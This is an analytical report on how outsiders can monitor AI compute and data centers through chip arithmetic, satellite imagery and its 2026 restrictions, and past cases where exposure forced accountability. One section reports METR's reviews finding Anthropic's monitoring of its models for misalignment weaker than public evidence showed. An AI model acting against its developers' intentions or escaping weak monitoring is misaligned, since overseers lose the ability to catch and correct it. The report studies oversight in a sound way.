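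Cunningham tested whether these numbers made sense. For inference, three to five Ascend chips can do the work of one recent Nvidia chip, so Liang's ratio of four to one was reasonable. For training a frontier model, Cunningham puts the ratio at eight or ten to one, which would make the 16,000 chips equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham also compared the fleet's capacity with customer demand, estimated from DeepSeek's revenue and prices at roughly 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The fleet could realistically process about 3 to 5 trillion with the larger version of V4, or 11 to 17 trillion if it mostly ran the smaller one. Huawei's chips could therefore plausibly have served DeepSeek's customers and done much of the post-training.

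Going by the arithmetic alone, they could also have done the pre-training. Cunningham estimates that LongCat took about 1.7 million chip-days on an older Ascend chip. At that rate, 16,000 chips would finish a run of the same size in about 106 days. Cunningham concludes only that the evidence does not establish that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei hardware, and thinks DeepSeek still appears to reserve Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

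More satellite images would probably not settle the question. The whole Huawei fleet would draw about 23 MW, less than half the size of the smallest sites that the Federation of American Scientists recommends looking for, and finding it would not show which stage of training happened there. Delivery dates would be more useful, because chips that arrived after April can't have trained the preview. DeepSeek's own records could answer the question directly. The most specific evidence so far came from a leak, which a foreign government can't plan on.

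Meituan's claim that it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips can be checked more thoroughly, because Meituan published more, and the claim holds up. Meituan did not name the chips, but it said they had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 gigabytes. This rules out Huawei's Ascend 910C, with 128 gigabytes, and the 950 series, with at least 112, but not the older 910B, which has 64 gigabytes. Cunningham assumed 30 per cent utilisation, a rate Huawei had reported for another large run, and allowed for time lost to failures. On those assumptions, 50,000 910Bs would have finished the training in about 33 days, which is feasible.

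Passing this test makes Meituan's account credible but does not prove it. Meituan supplied the number of tokens, the number of chips and the clue about memory, so a company that had secretly used Nvidia chips could have published equally consistent figures. There is no sign that Meituan did so. An outside check of this kind is best at exposing physically impossible claims, which a careful liar would avoid.

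### What only access reveals

Outsiders cannot infer some of the most important facts about a model from its size or electricity use, including whether it behaves as its developer intended and whether the developer would notice if it didn't. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's Mythos 5 model together with one identified only as "Model 2". An outsider could not have learned from satellite images that Model 2 existed.

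METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, saw the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called Anthropic's argument "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

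This review was fairly light and based only on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Outside readers thus learned that the public evidence had been too favorable, but they could not examine the examples that showed this.

METR had much more access for a second assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for any limit on compute because a company whose models help it find better methods can make more progress with the same chips. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold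 for this kind of risk.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and it would be stronger for a report written for foreign governments. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A ministry abroad can use that table to see which topics are missing, but it has to take METR's word for what the evidence showed.

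## Who can cut off independent monitoring, and can publication do harm?

An evaluator such as METR sees only what an AI company agrees to show it. Researchers who use satellite images don't need the company's permission, but they depend on whoever supplies the images, and in 2026 the American government interrupted that supply with just a request.

### The blackout of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf states. For about a week, journalists could get images of the war within hours. On 6 March Planet, whose archive had helped researchers date China's silo fields, began delaying new images of the Gulf states by 96 hours. The delay did not at first cover Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Within days, Planet lengthened it to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran and nearby allied bases.

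On 4 April Planet stopped releasing recent images of the region and backdated the policy to 9 March. It would make exceptions case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Planet expected to keep the policy until the war ended, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*.

Planet told its customers that the US government had asked all providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold", according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), an investigation by an American journalism magazine. This was a request, not a legal order. Vantor (formerly Maxar), the other large American supplier, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, which doesn't quite fit Planet's account. Vantor was already applying its own limits on who may order or buy images of places where American and allied forces are active, so the government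 may not have needed to ask it.

Planet has partly restored access to its images. In early July it reopened about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, which showed damage at nearly 800 military sites in Iran, according to Кенер's *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (2026). American attacks resumed on 7 July. In late November, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) still described access as only partially restored.

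A notice from an image reseller is more worrying for anyone who monitors data centers. In October, Apollo Mapping told customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that for about six months it had been unable to deliver sharp images of certain "security zones", mostly in the Middle East but also in Europe and North America. The zones had since shrunk considerably. Apollo did not list them, and there is no sign that they were drawn around data centers. But Epoch AI has bought images of American data centers through Apollo, and a similar restriction could prevent Apollo from delivering those too.

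#### What journalists could no longer check

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied that the United States was involved. Journalists concluded from satellite images and videos that the missile was probably an American Tomahawk. A US military investigation later reached the same conclusion, according to news reports cited in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

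They could do this because the strike came a week before Planet's first delay. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that images matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the parties are still disputing what happened. The 14-day delay forced investigators to qualify their early findings, and the indefinite hold then took away the images that could have confirmed them later. Iran had meanwhile cut off its own internet, so fewer photographs came from the ground, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Investigators normally check satellite images against photographs from the ground, and they lost much of both.

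The Washington Post worked around the problem by comparing satellite images that Iran had published to advertise its successes with older Planet images and free European ones. Its reporters found 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged. Ten of the structures did not appear in Iran's images, but the investigation still depended on pictures that one side in the war had selected.

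Specialists disagree about why the government wanted the hold. The government said it wanted to keep Iran from using the images to target American and allied forces. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies thought a two-week delay would have solved that problem, and guessed that the government wanted a longer hold out of embarrassment. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, quoted in *'It probably will start a precedent'* (Gohd, 2026), also thought the policy did more to limit what Americans could understand than to change the battlefield. Neither had inside knowledge of the decision. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had said that open source was "not the place to determine what did or did not happen", which suggests that he would not mind the images being unavailable.

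### Why a request was enough

Since 1992, every American company that operates imaging satellites has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The licence lets the government order the company to withhold images for national security, a power known as *shutter control*. Because the order goes to a satellite operator and not to a newspaper, it largely avoids the constitutional protection of the press. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the government has never formally used shutter control.

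A formal order would also have had to follow rules revised in 2020, which say a restriction must apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". An indefinite hold on an entire region would have been hard to defend under that standard, which a voluntary request didn't have to meet.

Companies have strong reasons to agree to such requests. The American government is their biggest customer, as Ballinger and Toombs (2026) point out in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*. Planet's defence and intelligence business grew by more than half in 2025. Kruczek (2026) reports in *When Washington Closes the Shutter* that Planet's shares rose more than 16 per cent in the days around the April announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the blackout to hurt the company.

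The government may soon have more formal influence over commercial satellite companies. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported on 2 December that the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, starting with the companies that regularly supply the administration.

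#### Earlier restrictions

In October 2001, as the United States began bombing Afghanistan, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to every image of the country from Ikonos, then the only commercial satellite with one-metre resolution. Kruczek puts the initial price at a little over $1.9 million. Nobody could challenge the purchase as censorship, because the seller had willingly signed a contract. Buying up all commercial images of a country at that resolution would cost far more now, since Planet alone operates more than 200 satellites.

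Congress restricted images of Israel differently, barring American companies from 1997 from selling any that were sharper than those available from foreign suppliers. Regulators interpreted this as a two-metre limit and kept it long after foreign companies were selling sharper ones. They relaxed it to 40 centimetres only in 2020, when they acknowledged that twelve companies in eight countries already exceeded the old limit.

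Even an ally can lose access to satellite images supplied by Washington. In 2025 the Trump administration suspended Ukraine's use of commercial images that the American government had bought, as part of a pause in aid and intelligence. The images were unclassified, but Ukraine got them through an American account. Vantor and similar companies then noticed more interest from governments that wanted their own satellites. An excluded state that relied on images donated by Washington could lose them in the same way, and would have even less claim on American goodwill than Ukraine had.

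### Other suppliers and the governments behind them

Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the places American companies had stopped showing. European companies did too, and their new customers included energy traders, insurers and shipping firms as well as news organisations, according to SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap*. A government that wanted to watch data centers could buy images from several suppliers, but each is subject to some state's authority.

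| Supplier | Approximate resolution | What it can show at a data center | Who can restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 (free) | 10 metres | Cleared land, large roofs, dates of construction | EU member states |
| Planet | 3–5 metres daily; under 1 metre on some satellites | Construction in detail; main equipment in the sharper images | United States |
| Vantor | 30 centimetres | Generators, substations, large and medium cooling fans | United States |
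| Airbus | 30 centimetres | The same | France, and possibly the EU |
| Chinese companies | 30–75 centimetres | Main equipment; fans in the best images | China |
| Indian satellites | 30 centimetres at best | Main equipment and many fans | India |

Paid satellite images show much more detail than free ones. A data hall 300 metres long and 100 metres wide covers about 300 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image, so anyone can see when it gets a roof. A cooling tower fan 5.5 metres across would be only half a pixel wide in that image, but about 18 pixels wide in a paid image with 30-centimetre resolution. The Federation of American Scientists advises that 50-centimetre resolution is enough for the main features of a site, though not for the small fans on air-cooled chillers. Without sharp images, a ministry could still date a data center's construction but could not estimate its power from the cooling.

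Airbus is therefore the most important alternative to American suppliers, and a single image costs in the low hundreds of dollars. It would not tell CJR how it was handling images of the war, saying only that it followed the applicable rules. A 2008 French law lets the government restrict the distribution of satellite data to protect national interests.

#### Europe's unannounced delays

The free European images proved less dependable than their users had assumed. On 26 May 2026 the United States asked the European Union to delay Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data over part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours. The EU agreed in July, arguing in the Council of the European Union's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) that other states or armed groups could use the images to threaten European or allied interests. About two weeks later it published a correction declaring the decision null and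 void, but the delay continued.

Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, found this by examining when images became available on the public website. The same analysis, done for Bellingcat, showed that images of Gaza, parts of Israel and the West Bank, and the eastern Mediterranean had also appeared a day late since 28 March, a delay the EU had never announced. Williams found two further areas with delays dating from 2025. AFP's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026) reports that a week after the investigation appeared, the European Commission acknowledged "restrictive measures" but would not confirm where they applied. The Commission said the procedures were not public unless the Council decided otherwise.

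A 24-hour delay would hardly affect anyone who monitors data centers, because they take months to build. Even Planet's 14-day delay would be tolerable, since Epoch AI's researchers worked with gaps of more than three months between images at Horinger. The greater danger would be an indefinite hold, or a secret one that led researchers to blame missing images on bad weather or a lack of customers. The European case also shows that a request from Washington can affect suppliers that Washington does not license. The EU says its member states take such decisions unanimously, so any one of them could have refused.

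#### Buying from a rival

A state that wanted to watch American data centers could turn to Chinese suppliers, which have no obvious reason to protect American secrets. American and European suppliers could cover China. This would work well as long as the United States and China remained rivals. But if both belonged to an AI agreement that excluded others, they might share an interest in keeping outsiders from examining their sites.

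Chinese images carry another risk. In May 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies that it accused of supplying satellite images to Iran. One of them, MizarVision, had also published pictures of American military activity. Washington can therefore make it risky to deal with some foreign suppliers, even though it can't switch off their satellites. A small country whose ministries pay through American banks would have to take that risk seriously.

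Buyers would also need to check that a supplier with political motives had not altered the images. A ministry could use the Washington Post's method, comparing a sharp Chinese image of a site in Texas with a coarse European one from the same week. This would expose an invented building, but not a few added or missing fans.

India gives buyers a supplier outside both camps. Its government satellite Cartosat-3 can take images at about 30 centimetres, but the state both operates the satellite and authorises private companies to sell images. Resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany offer images from several countries, so buyers at least don't have to depend on one government. Bill Greer, a former project manager at Maxar, is planning a satellite for humanitarian and journalistic use through his non-profit group, Common Space. The group would have to find a legal home outside American control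 and raise the money to build and launch it. The organisers of the French plan for an international satellite agency also had trouble raising money.

### Pressure on the monitors themselves

Governments can also go after the people who interpret the evidence. The Norwegian case of Nils Petter Gleditsch and Owen Wilkes is a warning because it happened in a democracy and involved no leaked documents. In 1979 the two men, who worked at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, published a report on Norway's Cold War electronic intelligence stations. They based it on sources such as telephone directories and on what they could see from places open to the public.

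Prosecutors argued that public facts could become a secret once somebody had put them together. An Oslo court convicted both researchers in 1981 and gave them suspended prison sentences and fines. Norway's Supreme Court upheld the convictions the following year.

This reasoning would threaten almost any good open-source study, including Epoch AI's database, because such studies combine many sources to learn something that none of them reveals alone. But commercial data centers are not military intelligence stations, and a prosecutor in most democracies would struggle to argue that details of their cooling fans are a state secret. That could change if governments began to treat frontier AI as a military asset. Researchers could reduce the risk by working in a country that neither owns the sites nor is allied with the owner.

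Confidentiality agreements are a more ordinary obstacle. American local officials often sign them with data center developers, sometimes before they know which company will use the site. The public may then see only the name of a shell company until construction is well under way. Water records are useful to monitors because they reveal something about cooling, but officials may try to keep these secret too. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court against a newspaper, The Oregonian, to keep Google's water use secret. The city gave up the next year, and the records showed that Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water. The newspaper got the records under an open-records law, but only after fighting for more than a year.

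China has restricted foreign access to records. In 2023 some foreign clients of Wind, a large Chinese financial data service, lost access to some of its company data, and popular services for searching company registers became harder to use from abroad. That July, a revised counter-espionage law extended the offence of espionage to cover documents and data bearing on national security. A Chinese resident who sends a foreign researcher a tender for AI servers now takes a larger personal risk than the researcher. These limits harm monitoring more than similar ones would in the United States, because researchers already had fewer Chinese records to work with.

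### Do published locations help attackers?

People can have legitimate reasons to keep a data center's details private, such as protecting it from attack. In March 2026 Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. The attacks disrupted cloud services that ordinary businesses in the region depended on. A public database that gives a site's coordinates and marks its substation and cooling equipment in a sharp image could make an attack somewhat easier to plan.

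The strikes alone do not show where the attackers got their information. Molfar, a Ukrainian investigative firm, made the best-known attempt to measure the danger. It examined 321 Russian missile strikes and found that somebody had ordered satellite images of the exact location a few days before 277 of them, or 86 per cent, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Satellite cos. sell images of Ukrainian locations later targeted by Russian missiles*. The centre asked eight satellite companies to comment, and none replied.

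The figure is alarming, but it doesn't prove that Russia ordered the images. Many customers, including journalists, insurers and Ukraine's allies, order images of Ukrainian cities, airfields and power stations. To interpret the 86 per cent, a reader would need to know how often customers ordered images of similar sites that Russia did not attack. If that rate was also around 86 per cent, we could infer nothing about targeting from the orders, but if it was 10 per cent, they would be strong evidence that somebody was using commercial images to choose or prepare targets.

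#### Attackers with their own images

The usual reply is that a capable attacker doesn't need a researcher's help. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American supplier in 2026. News organisations reported that Iran received targeting data from Russia and images from China, and the Financial Times found that it had acquired a Chinese-built satellite in 2024. Middle East Monitor ran a similar headline in September, *Russian satellites likely gave Iran targeting edge against US assets* (2026). Evan Hill, a Washington Post reporter, concluded from Iran's own pictures that its targeting was quite good. If this is right, the American restrictions kept images from journalists and aid workers while doing little to hinder Iran.

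The reply is weaker for attackers without such friends. A small armed group or a lone saboteur may have no access to military satellites and no skill in reading images. An annotated picture of a site's power supply would be more useful to them than the raw image, because somebody has already done the analysis. Iran's sources may also have been good but slow, in which case fresh commercial images could still have helped. Even so, the locations of most large data centers are already known, because companies announce them, local newspapers photograph them and thousands of people work on the building sites.

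#### Delay or less detail

Planet's first response, a delay of a few days, works for targets that move, because a ship or a missile launcher will usually be gone by the time the image appears. But a data center stays in place, so a delay gives it little protection from a first attack. The delay does help after an attack, when the attacker could use fresh images to see what the drones had missed and decide whether to strike again.

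For fixed sites, researchers can instead leave out detail. They could publish a data center's estimated power, its chips and the month it started operating without marking the cables and transformers that keep it running. Epoch AI already does something similar with its older list of Chinese clusters. The EU seems to have tried reducing detail for moving targets. In April 2025, Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* compared two versions of the same Sentinel-2 pass, published 48 hours apart, and suggested that the first version was degraded to give the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, inaccurate ship positions.

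Leaving out detail makes errors like the misread valley near Kunming harder to catch. If a researcher blurs a data center's cooling equipment, readers can't count the fans for themselves. One compromise is to publish the result and method but show the sharp images only to other qualified researchers, including some who have reason to doubt the finding.

Neither the satellite company nor the government it sells to should choose who qualifies. In October 2024, 13 news organisations investigating the deaths of journalists in Gaza complained in an open letter, published in Forbidden Stories' *Gaza Project* (2024), that Maxar had not answered their requests for a single image in more than three months. Case-by-case release of the kind Planet promised in April 2026 can easily leave requests unanswered too.

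The hardest case would be a large, unannounced data center. Publishing its location might tell an attacker something new, but it would also inform every government that had relied on the owner's promises. A researcher who found one could first give the coordinates to a few independent analysts in different countries. If they agreed on what it was, withholding the town's name would offer little protection, because anyone with Sentinel-2 images and a rough idea of the region could start looking for the building.

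## Has exposure ever made powerful actors answer for their conduct?

A researcher who reveals a hidden site supplies only one of the four parts of accountability. Exposure has mostly worked where another body already had the other three: a standard to apply, the right to demand an answer and a penalty to impose. It made Iran, several European governments and one American company answer for their conduct, but it had little effect on China over its missile silos or on the United States over its secret prisons.

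### China's silos

The discovery of three silo fields in the summer of 2021 put no visible pressure on Beijing. On 30 July, four days after researchers announced the field near Hami, the Chinese Foreign Ministry told the Associated Press that it was not aware of the situation. Bugos and Masterson had found no official Chinese response by September. Some Chinese media suggested that the silos were wind farms.

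No treaty limited how many silos China could build, and no international body could summon Chinese officials to explain how 300 new ones fitted their country's promise to negotiate on disarmament. American and Chinese officials held a round of arms control talks in November 2023, but China suspended further talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

China roughly tripled the number of silos near Ordos after the field became public. Work was so far along by then that China would have had to abandon a large investment to satisfy its critics.

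The US military welcomed the discoveries. In August 2021, Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, said of the researchers' work, "I usually have to pay someone to do that." He suggested that they keep looking, according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking For More Chinese Missile Silos*. The Pentagon had warned about China's nuclear expansion in 2020 but had published little evidence, and some critics had doubted the warning. The War Zone reported that the silo fields seemed to have persuaded some of them, and found it curious that the Pentagon had left the publishing to private groups when it could have released unclassified images itself.

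In response to the images, the State Department urged Beijing to discuss practical ways to avoid an arms race, while Republicans in Congress called for faster modernisation of American nuclear weapons.

Anyone could look at the images, but the United States was much better placed than most countries to act on them. Mongolia, for example, borders all three regions where China built the fields. Its government learned as much from the images as China's critics in Washington did, but it had no comparable weapons programme to speed up and little to offer China in exchange for restraint.

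### Natanz

Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz had a very different history, because Iran had already accepted international inspections.

The Natanz plant became public in stages. On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The group had the locations right but described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. American intelligence agencies were reportedly already watching the site and suspected it was for enrichment, but had not told the public. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, published commercial satellite images of Natanz and identified it as a probable centrifuge plant. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs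 need.

The exiles told the public where the site was, and the Institute provided pictures and a convincing explanation of what the buildings were for. It is less clear how independent this work was of governments, since journalists have since reported that an intelligence service may have passed the exiles their information.

Iran probably did not breach its inspection terms just by building the plant in secret, because the terms then in force required it to give the IAEA a new plant's design only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. But the publicity gave the inspectors a reason to ask for a visit, and Iran could not easily refuse. Iran delayed the visit until February 2003, when IAEA director Mohamed ElBaradei saw a pilot plant with about 160 finished centrifuges and parts for many more. Iran then agreed to report any new nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one.

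The inspectors now had questions about more than the buildings. In June 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had failed to declare uranium it imported in 1991. Swabs from Natanz contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran blamed on contaminated equipment from abroad. In September the IAEA's board, made up of about three dozen governments, gave Iran until the end of October to account for its programme. Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. In November the IAEA reported that Iran had been developing centrifuges in secret for 18 years.

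The satellite images helped inspectors gain access, and the inspectors then found breaches that were not visible from space. Iran also faced the threat of being reported to the UN Security Council, which could impose sanctions. After Iran restarted its enrichment work, the IAEA's board reported it to the Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December.

The sanctions did not stop the programme, which grew for years afterwards. Israel and the United States bombed Natanz in June 2025. Iran had been made to answer for its conduct, but the outcome is hard to call a success for peaceful accountability.

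Natanz is also a poor precedent for states excluded from an AI agreement, because they would want to question its upper tier. Iran belonged to the lower tier of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States had a seat on the IAEA board that questioned it. If an exile group had revealed a new American weapons plant, the IAEA would have had no right to inspect it.

### The CIA's detention flights

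After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the CIA secretly flew terrorism suspects to its own prisons abroad or to foreign governments, some of which tortured them. It used civilian aircraft, which need flight plans, landing slots and registration numbers painted on the outside. Hobbyists photograph aircraft and post their registration numbers online with the place and date.

Journalists used aircraft registration numbers to reconstruct individual flights. In May 2004 a Swedish television programme reported that a Gulfstream jet registered as N379P had taken two Egyptian asylum seekers from Stockholm to Cairo in December 2001. The American aircraft register named a Massachusetts company as the owner, but reporters found little evidence that its executives existed. The jet later flew under a new registration, but hobbyists could still recognise it because the manufacturer's serial number had stayed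 the same.

The flight records were most valuable when they matched a prisoner's story. Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, said that Macedonian police had seized him on the last day of 2003, held him in a hotel and handed him to Americans, who flew him to Afghanistan. The CIA had confused him with somebody else. Flight logs that he could not have influenced supported his account. They showed that a Boeing 737 registered as N313P arrived in Skopje from Majorca on the evening of 23 January 2004 and left a few hours later for Baghdad and Kabul.

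In November 2005 The Washington Post reported that the CIA had held prisoners in eastern Europe. It did not name the countries, at the request of American officials. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, named Poland and Romania within days, based partly on flight records.

#### Who demanded answers

European institutions had the power to follow up this evidence. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. Its secretary general used a power in the Convention to require every member government to explain how its laws prevented secret detention. The Council's parliamentary assembly appointed a Swiss senator, Dick Marty, to investigate, and he obtained flight data from Europe's air traffic agency. A committee of the European Parliament counted at least 1,245 flights by CIA aircraft through European airspace or airports between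 2001 and 2005. Many may have carried no prisoners, so the total was much weaker evidence than the single flight from Skopje.

Neither parliamentary inquiry could punish a government or force it to hand over documents, but the European Court of Human Rights could issue binding judgments. In December 2012 it held Macedonia responsible for el-Masri's treatment, including his torture by the CIA team at Skopje airport, and awarded him €60,000. Macedonia apologised in 2018. The court also ruled against Poland in 2014, Italy in 2016, and Romania and Lithuania in 2018.

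The Polish cases show that incomplete evidence can carry more weight when a government has a duty to answer. Flight data placed CIA aircraft at Szymany, a small airport in northern Poland, although some of the flight plans had named Warsaw. Outsiders could not see who was on board. The court asked the Polish government for documents. When the government did not provide them properly, the judges drew conclusions against it, whereas a researcher who gets no reply from a government can only report that it did not answer.

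The United States had not joined the Convention, so the court could not rule against it. President George W. Bush acknowledged the secret prisons in September 2006, but American courts dismissed el-Masri's lawsuit after the government argued that a trial would reveal state secrets. A Justice Department criminal investigation into the CIA's treatment of detainees ended in 2012 without charges. The US Senate's intelligence committee published a damning summary of the programme in 2014, but its staff had worked from millions of pages of the CIA's own records. An Italian court convicted more than twenty Americans in their absence for kidnapping a cleric in Milan, but the United States did not extradite any of them.

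The flight records thus had the most effect on the countries that had helped the CIA. Excluded states that monitor AI could likewise have the most effect on countries that help the leading powers. Malaysia, for instance, might be easier to question about the data centers it hosts than the American or Chinese companies that rent them.

### xAI's gas turbines

xAI has faced more serious legal trouble at home than the CIA did, over something much more mundane. When it opened its first Colossus data center in Memphis in 2024, it supplied part of the power with gas turbines. Residents noticed them. That August the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a non-profit legal group, asked the county health department for the site's air permits, and the department found none. This comes from Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, an account by the lawyers who later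 took xAI to court. In January 2025 the company applied for a permit to run 15 turbines.

SELC then arranged for an aircraft to photograph the site. An image dated 31 March 2025 showed 35 turbines. The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, replied that only 15 were running, so SELC arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, and its images showed more than 30 in operation.

xAI and the county did not accept that anyone had broken the law. *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis* (Sainz, 2025) reports that xAI told the Associated Press the turbines were "operating in compliance with all applicable laws", and that officials cited an exemption for equipment that stays less than a year. The county's lawyer later said that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told the health department that temporary turbines needed no permit. The Tri-State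 Defender reported that xAI's lawyer called the law "clear as mud". The Federation of American Scientists describes the 35 turbines as a clear violation, but the local appeals board never decided whether they were.

On 17 June 2025 SELC gave formal notice that the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, intended to sue xAI. The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, requires this notice before citizens can sue. xAI then removed the turbines it had no permit for. On 2 July the county approved the other 15, with equipment to cut their emissions. A satellite image from October shows 12 turbines.

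SELC's timeline implies that the threat of a lawsuit caused the removals. The threat probably helped, but xAI had called the turbines temporary, and the local utility expected to double the site's grid supply that autumn. Removing the turbines also strengthened xAI's legal position. In December the appeals board voted six to one to dismiss the NAACP's challenge to the permit, and SELC says the board treated the dispute as moot.

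#### The same dispute across the state line

By then xAI was running more unpermitted turbines nearby. In July 2025 an affiliate had bought a former power station site in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis. Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that month that the turbines did not need permits, because they sat on trailers and would stay less than a year. The public first learned in November that the turbines were running, when neighbours complained about the noise.

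In January 2026 the EPA stated that even portable turbines needed permits. Nearly two weeks later, journalists from the non-profit newsroom Floodlight used a thermal drone to film turbines running at Southaven, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. The regulator still considered them exempt, Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reported. The NAACP sued in April, when it counted at least 27 turbines. By July the regulator had counted 69, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. They could generate about 1,775 MW.

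In June the Justice Department and Mississippi's governor sided with xAI and urged the court to dismiss the case. A Pentagon official told the court that xAI's Grok model "provides critical support" to the armed forces and had played a part in recent attacks on Iran, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The Pentagon is an xAI customer.

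On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown let the federal government take part in the NAACP's suit against xAI over gas turbines in Mississippi, but rejected its claim that it could have the suit dismissed (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). On 30 October she also denied xAI's own request to dismiss it. She found that the turbines did not qualify as mobile equipment exempt from permits and that the Mississippi regulator's opinion did not bind the court (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether xAI is liable.

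The company has agreed with Mississippi to remove all 69 turbines by July 2027, according to the Memphis Flyer. It had removed the first 11 by the end of August (Hardiman, 2026, *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*).

#### How much the penalty could hurt

The NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or up to $45 million for one violation lasting a year. Gaffney cites an estimate by the research firm Cleanview that AI data centers earn $10–12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the 495 MW that the NAACP attributed to the first 27 turbines could support roughly $5–6 billion in annual revenue, and a $45 million fine would be less than 1 per cent of that. If the court treated each turbine as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion, or a fifth to a quarter of the revenue. An order to switch off the turbines could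 cost the company far more than the $45 million fine.

The photographs had legal force because the Clean Air Act set a standard and let private citizens enforce it. Those citizens also had to have something at stake. Judge Brown wrote that people who bring these suits "seek penalties that redress harm to themselves", and she confirmed the NAACP's right to sue (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*). A ministry in Nairobi could buy an equally good picture of Southaven, but it would have no such stake because nobody in Nairobi breathes the exhaust.

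### Does exposure deter misconduct or drive it out of sight?

People who favour exposure argue that governments and companies care about their reputations and will behave better if they expect outsiders to catch them. There is some evidence for this. The CIA closed its prison in Romania within days of the Washington Post's story in November 2005. xAI removed its extra turbines from the first Memphis site within months of the photographs.

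But in both cases similar activity continued elsewhere. The CIA kept a prison open in Lithuania until March 2006. xAI eventually had almost twice as many turbines at Southaven as appeared in the Memphis photographs, though Colossus 2 would have needed a lot of power in any case. After the exposure of Natanz, Iran secretly built a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, which Western leaders revealed in 2009. Iran may have made that choice more from fear of bombing than of publicity.

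India is a clearer example of a government learning to hide after being exposed. In 1995 American diplomats used satellite images to press India to call off a nuclear test it seemed to be preparing, and India held off for more than two years. Before its tests in May 1998, its engineers worked largely at night and timed their activity to avoid the satellites, and American intelligence missed the preparations.

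Research on human rights also offers only limited evidence that governments behave better to protect their reputations. The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton studied publicity about abuses in 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. Governments often improved political rights after public criticism, but they rarely reduced killings and torture, which sometimes increased. Publicity may therefore work best on conduct that a government can change easily.

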